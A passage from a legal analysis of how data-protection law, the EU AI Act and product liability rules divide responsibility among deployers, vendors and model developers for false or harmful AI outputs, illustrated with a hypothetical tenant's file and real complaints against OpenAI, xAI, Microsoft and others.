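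| The model scores housing applicants unfairly | Fairness, protection by design, impact assessment | Association | Both for the scores; association alone for its final decisions | Association can review or drop the scores; vendor can change the instructions; developer can retrain |
| The service shows one user another user's data | Security | Association, and each processor for its own systems | Both, and the vendor for its own systems | Whichever company runs the faulty system |

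The law works best for the leak. If a fault on the developer's servers sends one landlord's prompt to another, Article 32 applies to the developer whether it is a controller or a processor, and the developer can fix the fault. The association must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It depends on its suppliers to tell it about the breach promptly.

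A memorised address is an intermediate case. The developer remains a controller for the training even if it is only a processor for the association's prompts. The person whose address appears can therefore complain to the developer directly, even if she is not the association's tenant. If the weights contain her address, the developer has a duty to act and some ability to do so, although the unlearning experiments suggest that it may only be able to make the address hard to extract rather than remove it.

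The choice between the two readings matters most for the invented conviction. If the association is the sole controller, the developer has no direct duty to make the summary accurate, even though it can change the model's weights. Under joint control, the developer would have that duty too, but would need only to take reasonable steps. A developer that had tested for invented facts and reduced them might comply even if the model still occasionally produced one.

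A customer can do a good deal about biased scoring without access to the weights. The association could take 500 past applications, make a copy of each that differs only in the applicant's apparent nationality, and compare the scores. A consistent gap would give it good reason to stop using the scores. An impact assessment should prompt this sort of check, and lack of access to the training data is a poor excuse for skipping it. But dropping the scores protects only the association's own applicants, and the developer may go on supplying the same model to other landlords.

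### From the association back to the developer

When the developer has no duty of its own, the association has to impose obligations on it through contracts. Article 28 requires processors to provide sufficient guarantees that the processing will meet all the GDPR's requirements, including accuracy. If a model often invents convictions and its provider offers no way to reduce the problem, the association may have no right to use it for tenants' histories. The guarantees matter at purchase and for as long as the association uses the service.

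A processor must also help the controller answer people's requests about their data, but only "insofar as this is possible". Deleting a stored prompt is clearly possible, but retraining a model for one tenant probably goes beyond assistance. Article 28 also requires the contract to provide for help with the duties in Articles 32 to 36, which include security, breach notices and impact assessments. Those articles don't include protection by design, the duty most relevant to how a model works, so a customer that wants help with it has to negotiate for it.

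If the association and the developer were joint controllers, the association could instead rely on the agreement between them under Article 26. Kathryn Wynn of Pinsent Masons says joint controllers must allocate responsibilities to the party "best placed to manage compliance". For the tenant's summary, the association could handle her request and correct the file, while the developer tested the model for invented facts and worked on its weights. Article 26 doesn't guarantee that division, and a developer could still use its standard terms to assign most of the work to its customer.

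### Compensation and fines

Article 82 entitles people to compensation for financial loss and for harm such as distress caused by a breach of the GDPR. Unlike a controller, a processor is liable only if it broke a duty specifically directed at processors or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions.

Suppose a court awards the tenant €6,000 because the false conviction spread to contractors and neighbours. If the association and developer are jointly responsible, she can claim the whole sum from the association. If the court puts the developer's share at 75%, the association can then recover €4,500 from the developer. If the association is the sole controller and its suppliers broke none of their own duties, it bears the full €6,000 unless a contract provides otherwise.

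The association could argue that the developer acted outside its instructions, since the association had asked for a summary of a file and the model added a criminal record that the file did not contain. That argument has some force. However, model companies write most of their own instructions into their standard contracts, and the claim would be considerably weaker if the contract described the service as producing text that may be wrong. A malfunction is also different from a decision to use the data in another way.

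Fines follow the same division of duties. Article 83 sets a ceiling of €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the rules on design, security, impact assessments and processors' contracts. The ceiling doubles to €20 million or 4% for breaches of the Article 5 principles or of people's rights. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion:

- 2% × €10 billion = €200 million for a breach of, for example, Article 25 or Article 32;
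- 4% × €10 billion = €400 million for a breach of, for example, the accuracy principle or the right to erasure.

If the breaches concern the same or linked processing, the total fine cannot exceed the ceiling for the gravest breach, so the two amounts are not added together to make €600 million. Turnover can include that of the company's corporate group.

The maximum fine depends on the developer's role. As a processor, the developer could be fined up to €200 million if poor security exposed the tenant's file. It could not be fined under the accuracy principle for output falsely stating that she had a conviction, because that principle does not bind processors. As a joint controller, it could be fined up to €400 million for that output.

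The fixed amounts make the maximum fines larger, relative to turnover, for smaller organisations. For a housing association with a turnover of €40 million, 2% is only €800,000 and 4% is €1.6 million, so the higher fixed amounts of €10 million and €20 million apply. These are a quarter and a half of its annual turnover. The organisation that cannot change the weights therefore faces the heavier potential penalty for its size. Actual fines must be proportionate and should normally be far lower, and national law may limit fines on public bodies.

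In the Lithuanian app case, the Court of Justice held that regulators can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent breach. They can also fine it for what a processor did on its behalf, unless the processor pursued its own purposes or departed from the controller's arrangements in a way the controller could not reasonably have accepted. If the association chose its supplier carefully, tested the assistant and acted quickly on the tenant's complaint, it might not have been negligent. Without joint control, a regulator could then have nobody to fine for the false summary, even though the model may produce another.

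### Whether a small customer can walk away

The association might not need a duty on the developer if it could threaten to stop using the product. SCL's *ICO calls for evidence about allocating controllership* reports the regulator's position that organisations must have appropriate "expertise, resources and agency" to protect people when they process data. An organisation that lacks these should arguably refuse the product. If thousands of customers did so, developers would have to respond.

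Customers have occasionally had this effect, as with Anthropic's data-retention rule and the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365. These customers were large or shared the same objection. They also wanted terms that a lawyer could read before signing and compare with a competitor's. An occasional false report of a conviction is much harder to spot at that stage, and each landlord may come across only one.

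The sums are also small. Suppose the association pays its vendor €3,000 a year for the assistant, and €600 of that reaches the developer, which has a turnover of €10 billion. If 10,000 such customers left, the developer would lose €6 million, or 0.06% of its turnover. About 667,000 would have to leave before the loss matched the €400 million maximum fine. Few regulators would impose that maximum, so the comparison exaggerates the legal pressure, but losing one association would barely affect a developer's decision on whether to spend millions on retraining.

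Leaving may not solve the association's problem either. Brown notes that training foundation models requires so much capital that the market can support only a limited number of suppliers. The alternatives may also invent facts, and the association would have to test them from scratch. A vendor that has built its product around one model may be slow to change.

The association can protect its own tenants from the assistant's mistakes by stopping staff from using it. This does not help someone who has no subscription to cancel and whose address remains in the weights while other customers keep using the model.

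Customers could gain more influence by buying together. Under Recital 78, public tenders should take data protection by design into account, and Brown describes how the US government restricted its purchases of critical software to products that meet national security standards. A group of housing associations could require bidders to test their models on fictional tenancy files and agree to a maximum rate of unsupported statements. The winning supplier would then have an enforceable obligation, which it could pass on to the developer if the developer agreed. The tenant would usually have no right to enforce it herself.

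## Cases over what models say about people

The tenant's false conviction is a hypothetical example, but real people have complained or sued over similar errors, and over sexualised images that a model made of them. Most of these complaints and lawsuits have been against companies that offer chatbots to the public.

| Subject of the dispute | Company pursued, and its role | Law | Order | Change to the product |
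|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong birth date (Austria, 2024) | OpenAI, as controller for ChatGPT | GDPR | None reported | None to the model; OpenAI offered only to block |
| An invented murder conviction (Norway, 2025) | OpenAI, as controller for ChatGPT | GDPR | None reported | ChatGPT began searching the web |
| An invented embezzlement claim (Georgia, US, 2025) | OpenAI, as publisher | Defamation | None; OpenAI won | None required |
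| A false claim about funding (Hamburg, 2025) | xAI, as the party making the statement | Personality rights | Not to repeat the claim | Left to xAI |
| Sexualised images (Ireland, 2026) | X's Irish company, apparently as controller | GDPR | None reported | Limits on image editing |
| Sexualised images (UK, 2026) | X's Irish company and xAI | UK GDPR | None reported | The same limits |
| Invented crimes (Bavaria, 2024) | Microsoft, as operator of Copilot | Data-protection complaint | None reported | A block on the person's name |

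### A birth date OpenAI would not correct

In April 2024, noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, the group's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for him, and when he asked OpenAI to stop this, the company told him it was impossible. According to CPO Magazine, noyb also accused OpenAI of refusing to correct ChatGPT's output about individuals and offering only to filter or block requests tied to a name. The complaint followed a similar one in Poland in 2023.

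OpenAI had trained the model, ran it and offered the chatbot to the public, so it was a controller throughout. The dispute was about what a controller owes someone when it says it cannot make the correction.

According to noyb, OpenAI argued that it could not filter out the birth date without blocking everything else about Schrems, which would deprive the public of information about a public figure. The argument has some technical basis, because blocking only the date is harder than blocking every answer that contains his name. The model could still give his age or the year he turned 30. But the accuracy principle requires reasonable steps, and a filter that caught most of the false answers might well be one.

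A block hides a statement from users, whereas a correction replaces it with a true one. Erasure removes the data wherever the company holds it, possibly including the weights. Which of these would help Schrems depends on where the false date came from. If the model had memorised it from a web page, a block would leave the error in the weights, but if the date was a guess, there might be nothing stored to erase. Fortune reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI did not disclose what data had led to the false date or where that data came from, so Schrems could not find out which had happened.

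In its December 2024 consultation response, the ICO warned that output filters "may not be sufficient" to carry out deletion requests, since they do not remove the data from the model (Skadden's *ICO Publishes Outcomes of GenAI Consultation* (2025)). The ICO had originally argued that people's rights apply to data in the model itself as well as to training data, fine-tuning data and outputs. It reports that only three of the survey respondents, or 50%, agreed. The warning about filters applies more clearly to a memorised address than to a guessed birth date. If the false date exists only when the model generates it, a filter that reliably blocks it may achieve nearly as much as erasure.

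Campaigners want regulators to go further. Privacy International's *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI* calls filters inherently unreliable because they cannot cover every use. It argues that companies should not be allowed to distribute models, or sell services that rely on them, until they offer adequate ways for people to exercise their rights. That would probably take most large models off the market, because current unlearning methods work poorly. Italy's data protection authority took a milder step in this direction in 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It made ChatGPT's return conditional on, among other things, tools that let people object to processing and have their data corrected or erased.

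OpenAI has used cruder blocks than the one it described to Schrems. In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom it had falsely linked to a sexual harassment allegation. Such a block stops the false story, but also every true statement about that person and about anyone else with the same name. This is a considerable loss for a public figure, though a private individual might welcome it.

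The Austrian authority passed the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), because OpenAI had made its Irish company responsible for ChatGPT in the EU. The DPC received it in September 2024 and told the news site TechCrunch in March 2025 that it was still handling the complaint. It does not appear to have announced a decision since.

### An invented murder conviction in Norway

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill a third and was serving 21 years in prison. ChatGPT invented the murders but correctly gave the number and gender of his children and the name of his home town, as the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports. The true details made the story worse because any reader who knew Holmen could tell it was about him.

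In March 2025 noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that OpenAI had breached the accuracy principle. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the false output and adjust the model. It directed the complaint against OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Irish office did not make decisions about the product. If regulators reject that argument, the case could go to the Irish regulator along with the Austrian one. Neither complaint appears to have led to a decision.

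By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. It had begun to search the web when users asked about people, so it could draw on pages about him instead of relying on its weights. The housing association's vendor might use the same technique, called retrieval. It can work well for people who have accurate pages about them online, but it helps little when a search finds nothing.

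noyb maintained that the false data might remain in the model. This is more convincing for the details about his family and town, which the model may have memorised, than for the murders, which it probably assembled on the spot. noyb also pointed out that OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations for training by default. A user who discussed the false story with the chatbot could therefore have put it into the training data of a later model, and only then might there be something in the weights to erase.

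OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. noyb argues that a disclaimer does not suspend the duty to keep personal data accurate. That is probably right under the GDPR, although a warning may affect how much accuracy a service's purpose requires. In the United States, Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters faced a lawsuit for embezzling money from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI, partly because of its warnings and partly because the journalist had quickly realised that the claim was false. The court also found no negligence and no recoverable damages. Walters lost largely because nobody had believed the statement, but personal data can be inaccurate under the GDPR even if no reader believes it.

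### German orders under personality rights

German courts have moved faster than the regulators handling noyb's complaints, but on different legal grounds. On 23 September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI, the American company that develops the chatbot Grok. Grok, which answers users' questions publicly from its own account on the social network X, had posted that Campact, a German campaigning organisation, received a substantial part of its money from the state. Campact says it is funded by donations and takes no public money.

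The court treated Grok's post as a statement of fact. It attributed the post to xAI because the company had adopted the statement as its own by publishing it through Grok's account. It made no difference that software had composed the text. The order prohibits xAI from repeating the claim, and xAI can be fined up to €250,000 for each breach.

The Kiel Regional Court reached a similar conclusion about older technology in February 2024. A business-information website had wrongly announced that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. Its software had matched an official notice to the wrong company, and no one had checked the match. The operator argued in effect that the process was automatic. The court held the operator directly responsible because it had chosen to use that software to publish information.

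Both rulings rest on personality rights, the part of German civil law that protects a person's reputation and identity and, to some extent, those of organisations. Neither could have rested on data-protection law, because the GDPR protects only living people, while Campact is an association and the claimant in Kiel was a company. The courts therefore asked who had made the statement and did not need to ask who determined the purposes and means of any processing. The question they asked is simpler when the statement appears under a company's own name.

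An individual may need to rely on personality rights as well as the GDPR. In *Quirin Privatbank* (C-655/23), decided in September 2025, the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people no right to a court order forbidding a controller to repeat unlawful processing, at least where they are not asking for erasure. Member states may provide one under national law. Someone in Holmen's position who wants to prevent similar answers in future, and not just have one removed, may therefore have a better claim in a German civil court than before a data protection authority.

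The Hamburg order also differs from the accuracy principle in that it prohibits a result and leaves xAI to choose the method. Blocking answers that contain both "Campact" and "taxpayer" might work at first, but it would fail if Grok's output worded the claim differently, and German courts usually extend such orders to statements with the same core meaning. A court can impose the fine only if the company was at fault, so a developer that had done everything it reasonably could might still avoid paying.

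The tenant would find it hard to use the Hamburg decision against the developer of her association's model. Grok posted its claim publicly from an account in its own name, whereas the summary appeared in an internal tool under the vendor's brand, and the housing officer put it on file. A court might attribute the statement to the association, which adopted it by filing it, before considering the developer.

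### Grok's images and two companies

From late December 2025, X users asked Grok in public posts to edit photographs of real people to make them appear undressed or in sexual poses. The @Grok account replied with the edited images. Many of the images reportedly involved personal data of European users, including children, according to JURIST's *Ireland opens investigation into X's Grok images* (2026).

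This involved both xAI, which develops the model, and X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), which is in Ireland and provides X to people in Europe. They are legally separate, but xAI had bought X in March 2025, so the same owner could direct both.

The Irish authority is investigating only the platform. On 17 February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an inquiry into XIUC that covers both the apparent creation of the images and their publication on X. The version reproduced by Malta's data protection authority, IDPC's *Irish Data Protection Commission opens investigation into X* (2026), specifies images made through the @Grok account. RTÉ reports that Deputy Commissioner Graham Doyle called the inquiry large-scale and said it would examine XIUC's compliance with some of its fundamental obligations. One of these is the requirement to carry out an impact assessment, which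 applies to controllers. The DPC therefore seems to regard XIUC as a controller for both making and displaying the images, though opening an inquiry does not establish that it is one.

The choice of company may reflect jurisdiction as much as control. The DPC is X's lead regulator because X runs its EU operations from Ireland (Reuters' *Ireland opens probe into Musk's Grok AI over sexualised images* (2026)). A developer with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so any national regulator can investigate it, but none has a special responsibility to do so. The DPC had taken the same approach to training in April 2025, when it opened an inquiry into XIUC over the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, while noting that xAI develops the models (Data Protection Commission (2025)).

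XIUC could argue that users wrote the requests and that another company's model generated the images. Since *Russmedia*, the first argument is unlikely to protect a platform that publishes content for its own commercial purposes. The second is less settled, because Russmedia published content that others had made, and the Court did not consider who controls the creation of that content. But XIUC's service gave Grok an account, let users prompt it under anyone's photograph and published the result automatically. Those decisions determine which personal data the model receives and who sees the output, and the EDPB treats both as essential means.

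The ICO has opened formal investigations into XIUC and X.AI LLC. It is examining how they processed personal data in relation to Grok and the system's potential to generate harmful sexualised images and video (Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). Canada's privacy commissioner extended an existing investigation of X in January 2026 and opened one into xAI. The ICO's investigation, which Stan reports was still under way in October, could produce the first decision on how responsibility for an output is divided between the model's developer and the company that publishes the output. Because the two companies share an owner, XIUC does not depend on a distant supplier's standard terms, so the decision would be a weaker precedent for ordinary supply chains.

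X responded quickly with changes to the platform. On 9 January it limited image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers. Five days later it announced technical measures to stop the account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers. These measures restrict what people can request or receive, and neither company announced that it had retrained the model. In early February, reporters who tested Grok could still obtain sexualised pictures of people even when they told it that those people had not consented.

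Restricting one account also leaves the model available elsewhere. xAI offers Grok through its own app and sells access to its models through an API, and XIUC is presumably not the controller for either. The Irish inquiry could end with an order that makes X safe but does not directly affect the same model elsewhere. An order against xAI could reach further, so regulators have a practical reason to name both companies.

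Regulators have also used laws other than data-protection law. RTÉ reports that the European Commission opened an investigation into Grok under the Digital Services Act in January 2026.

### Changes agreed without a lawsuit

Some regulators have obtained changes by supervising developers directly. In 2025 the ICO set up a programme for foundation model developers and chose 11 of them. According to Stan, it considered how likely each company was to break the rules, how much of the UK market it held and whether it trained on riskier kinds of data. On 8 October 2026 it named ten that had made changes or committed to them: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO had paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, when it began the formal investigation into Grok.

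The changes include clearer information about the use of personal data, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards (DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026)). Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain its separate purposes for processing personal data at different stages of developing a model. Apple said it would update its privacy documentation and its legitimate interests assessment to describe its reasons for processing training data, its safety measures and its filters for excluding data.

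Both examples are changes to documents. They have some value, because people cannot object to training they have never heard of, and the regulator can check a company's filters against a written description. But Anthropic's and Apple's changes would not alter what a model says about Schrems or Holmen. The stronger ways to exercise rights might help them more, depending on whether a developer responds to a complaint with a correction or another block.

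The ICO also set out what it expects from companies that train models on personal data. Poireault lists four requirements:

- a lawful basis for the processing;
- meaningful transparency;
- ways for people to exercise their rights;
- evidence of safeguards that "materially reduce risk".

The last requirement comes closest to governing a model's behaviour, since a developer could hardly show that its safeguards worked without testing what the model reveals. The ICO addresses developers as controllers for training, so it does not first have to decide whether they are processors for their business customers. A safeguard that a developer builds into its model to meet the requirement could also benefit the housing association's tenants.

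According to Jameson in *Mind the gap*, the ICO's positions cover transparency, lawful basis, people's rights, whether models contain personal data, and special category data. Accuracy is not a separate topic in this guidance. The right to rectification falls under people's rights, but it helps only after someone has found an error.

Jameson sets out four conditions in the EDPB's draft scraping guidelines for developers that rely on *GC and Others* when they collect special category data incidentally. The processing must resemble a search engine's, the developer must not have intended to collect the data, and it must have been hard to tell in advance whether the collection would include any. The developer must also take measures to prevent the data from spreading. Under this last condition, the lawfulness of training would depend partly on the finished model's outputs, so a developer that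 let its model repeat people's diagnoses could lose its justification for having collected them.

The ICO accepts that current training practices present technical challenges for compliance, and it is raising what it calls "these boundaries of the law" with the government. It expects privacy technology to improve (Privacy Laws & Business). This leaves open whether developers will eventually change their methods to comply or ministers will change the law. The ICO did not announce a fine or a formal order against any of the ten, and it is monitoring whether they keep their commitments.

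Supervision can take effect sooner when a regulator acts before a product launches or training begins. The ICO (2026) says its earlier engagement with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta improved transparency and security, and stopped some processing until the companies could meet their legal obligations. It estimates that 18 million people in the UK use AI.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission routinely engages with companies early in the development of AI products. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, covers its supervision of AI products and services from 2021 to 2025. A unit for multinational technology companies reviews plans that the companies submit voluntarily and tries to influence the design before any processing starts, so that significant risks are found before a product reaches Europeans. The report breaks these engagements down by year,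 type of technology and the problems most often raised, and describes a significant increase over the period, partly because of generative AI.

Two known cases show that the DPC can obtain changes to training data and products, as well as paperwork, without first having to prove a breach. In June 2023, Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after the DPC said it had not received an impact assessment. Google released Bard the following month with more information and controls for users. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public posts at the DPC's request. When it went ahead in May 2025, it had improved its notices and objection form, and had added measures to remove identifying details and to filter the training data and the model's outputs.

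The method depends on companies' cooperation and on the DPC being their lead regulator. The report's observations on AI deal with transparency, legal basis, the right to object, collecting no more data than necessary, children and automated decisions. Neither the report nor the ICO's guidance has a separate heading for false statements about people, the subject of both of noyb's complaints.

### Businesses that use someone else's model

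Schrems, Holmen, Walters and Campact all pursued a developer over its own consumer chatbot. OpenAI or xAI had trained the model, ran it and published the answer, so a successful complainant would be dealing with the company that could change the weights. The Grok image inquiries are similar, because one owner controls both the model and the platform.

Decisions against a company that only used another developer's model are much rarer. The nearest example in data-protection law concerns Snap, which built Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, on OpenAI's technology. In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap, not OpenAI, because Snap might not have properly assessed the risks to users, particularly children. Snap revised its impact assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO concluded that the new version complied with the law and took no further action.

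The ICO thus treated Snap, the deployer, as a controller with a duty to assess the risks of a model it had not trained. Snap could meet that duty alone, because writing an impact assessment does not require access to the weights. The case did not involve a false statement about anyone, so the ICO did not have to decide what Snap should do about an error that only OpenAI could correct in the model itself.

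Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, had reported on criminal trials for years. In 2024 he found that Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's models, falsely described him as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered, including child abuse, and gave out his address and telephone number. The false statements probably arose because his name appeared beside those crimes in so many articles. Bernklau complained, and by his account Microsoft promised Bavaria's data protection authority that it would remove the content, but the false statements returned within days. Copilot later stopped answering questions about him.

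Microsoft is an unusual customer because it runs OpenAI's models on its own servers and can build elaborate filters around them. Even so, the only remedy that lasted was a block. A housing association in its position would have had to ask its vendor to add one.

Outside data-protection law, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable in February 2024 for what a chatbot on its website told a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages. A deployer therefore cannot assume that a court will hold its software supplier liable instead. But the chatbot had misstated a fare policy, and the airline could correct that information without retraining a model.

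No published European decision appears to hold a business responsible under data-protection law for a false statement about a person generated by a model it had bought rather than developed. One reason may be that such statements are hard to discover. Holmen discovered his invented conviction by typing his own name into a public chatbot. The tenant cannot use the association's assistant, so she would probably learn of a false statement about her only if she requested a copy of her file or a contractor mentioned it. If she then complained, the association could delete the sentence and apologise, and the regulator might reasonably close the case without contacting the developer.

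## Rules that bind developers whatever their data-protection role

A regulator that closes the tenant's case without contacting the developer may be applying data-protection law correctly, because the contracts make the developer a sub-processor. But other laws give a company duties because it made a product or put it on the market, regardless of who decides how to use the data. The EU's AI Act and new Product Liability Directive both do this, and China's rules on generative AI do so in part. We will assume the housing association is in an EU country, since Great Britain has adopted neither EU law.

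### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, a provider is a company that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The model is a component of the system, which is the product a person can use. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Neither role depends on whether the system processes personal data or on who determines the purposes and means of that processing.

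The companies behind the tenant's summary therefore have different roles under the two laws.

| Company | GDPR role under the contracts | AI Act role | Main AI Act duties for the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing association | Controller | Deployer | Few, unless its use counts as high-risk |
| Software vendor | Processor | Provider of an AI system | Make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious |
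| Developer | Sub-processor for the tenant's file; controller for its own training | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Document the model, inform the companies that build on it and publish a summary of the training content |

The vendor and the developer are thus each a processor of the tenant's file and a provider under the AI Act. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the developer keeps the duties for the model, and the company that builds the finished system takes on the duties for that system, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

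If a cloud company hosts the model or the vendor downloads the weights, the developer has no GDPR role in producing the summary, but it is still the model's provider under the AI Act.

### What a model provider must do

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to:

- keep technical documentation, including on training and testing, for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations;
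- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Developers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* explains that the AI Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must also test it, including by simulating attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

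These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can face them even if it is only a processor under the GDPR.

The information may not reach the company that needs it for data protection. Article 53 entitles the vendor to the model's documentation because the vendor builds the system. The association has no such right, although as controller it must assess the risks to its tenants. It would have to require the vendor to pass the documentation on, preferably in the purchase contract. The AI Act requires the provider to give deployers instructions only if the system is high-risk. Those instructions must cover accuracy and known risks, and the deployer must use them in its GDPR impact assessment.

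### When a customer becomes a provider

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model can become a model provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. Freshfields notes that if the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or one-third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

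Suppose the developer trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, and the vendor fine-tunes it on 3,000 tenancy files of 5,000 tokens each, going through them three times:

- 3,000 × 5,000 × 3 = 45 million tokens;
- 45 million ÷ 15 trillion = 0.0003%.

For a model of a given size, the computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the vendor would have to train on more than 100,000 times as much text to cross the threshold. The Commission expects few current modifications to cross it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company that does cross it has duties only for its own modification. The original developer can't create a new model in this sense, because all its later training counts as part of the same model's life cycle (Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025)).

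Under the GDPR, by contrast, a vendor that fine-tunes a model with personal data on its own initiative is normally a controller, no matter how little computing power it uses. The Commission's threshold suits risks that grow with a model's capabilities, but it is a poor measure of the risk to tenants, since a small training run can be enough for a model to memorise someone's medical history.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act (not Article 25 of the GDPR), a deployer can also become the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on such a system, modifies it substantially, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the association bought the assistant for summaries and starts using it to rank applicants for social housing that it allocates on the municipality's behalf. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's eligibility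 for essential public assistance, and the AI Act's preamble mentions housing assistance. The association would probably become the provider and would need to manage the system's risks, ensure its accuracy and show that it meets the AI Act's standards.

The vendor would then have to supply information and technical access, unless it had clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in its terms could leave the association with a provider's duties and very little help from the vendor. Here the AI Act depends on standard contracts almost as much as the GDPR does.

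### The dates after the 2026 omnibus

The association would not have those duties yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). A separate Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, is still a proposal.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
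| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine them |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new prohibitions; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for employment, credit or public assistance |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery |

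The new prohibitions cover AI for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, so they apply to the sort of output that Grok produced. They are unusual in the AI Act because they forbid a kind of result instead of prescribing a process.

The omnibus also widens the legal basis for processing sensitive data to test for bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A vendor might therefore be able to use data on ethnic origin to check whether its scores disadvantage a group of housing applicants. The GDPR's fairness requirement already applies to those scores, so the association can't wait until December 2027 to check them for bias.

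### Which duties cover the invented conviction

The duty that comes closest to covering an ordinary summary is the duty to inform companies that build on the model. If the developer knows that its model sometimes adds facts not in the source document, it should presumably tell the vendor, which could then check each summary against that document. But the developer would only have to describe the fault to comply, and could keep selling the model unchanged.

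Article 55 goes further by requiring developers of the largest models to reduce risks as well as describe them. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights, so a model that falsely accused many thousands of people of crimes might qualify. However, the EU's code of practice for these models concentrates on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, all of which are very different from a false sentence in one tenant's file.

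Article 15 of the AI Act requires accuracy only of high-risk systems, and summarising for a home visit is not a listed high-risk use. If the association used the assistant to rank applicants, the accuracy duty would fall on the system's provider, either the vendor or the association. The developer would have to agree in writing with that provider on the information and technical access it needs, but would have no accuracy duty of its own for the model.

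The tenant could complain to the authority that supervises AI products. The AI Act gives her no right to have the sentence corrected or to receive compensation, and it leaves her GDPR rights unchanged.

The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, as listed in the EDPB's 2026–2027 work programme. In June 2026, Roccia reported in *A view from Brussels* that a draft could appear soon and a final version by the end of the year. Gintarė Pažereckaitė, an EDPB official, said the guidelines would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability. They may let an organisation combine its GDPR impact assessment with the fundamental-rights assessment that the AI Act requires for some high-risk uses. That would save the association some paperwork, but its assessment would still depend on what the vendor and developer were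 willing to tell it.

### Software as a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove that anyone was negligent. The 1985 directive it replaces left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software, and its preamble adds AI systems and software used through the cloud. The directive excludes free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

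The vendor would be the manufacturer of the assistant. If the model made the assistant defective, the developer could be liable too, as the manufacturer of a component. Neither company's liability depends on whether it is a controller.

The directive also ties responsibility to the ability to change a product. Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. Now a manufacturer counts as controlling software for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through another company. It cannot use that defence if the defect was caused by something within its control, whether the software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. A company that hosts its own model can change it at any time, so the defence would rarely help it.

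But the directive compensates only certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use professionally.

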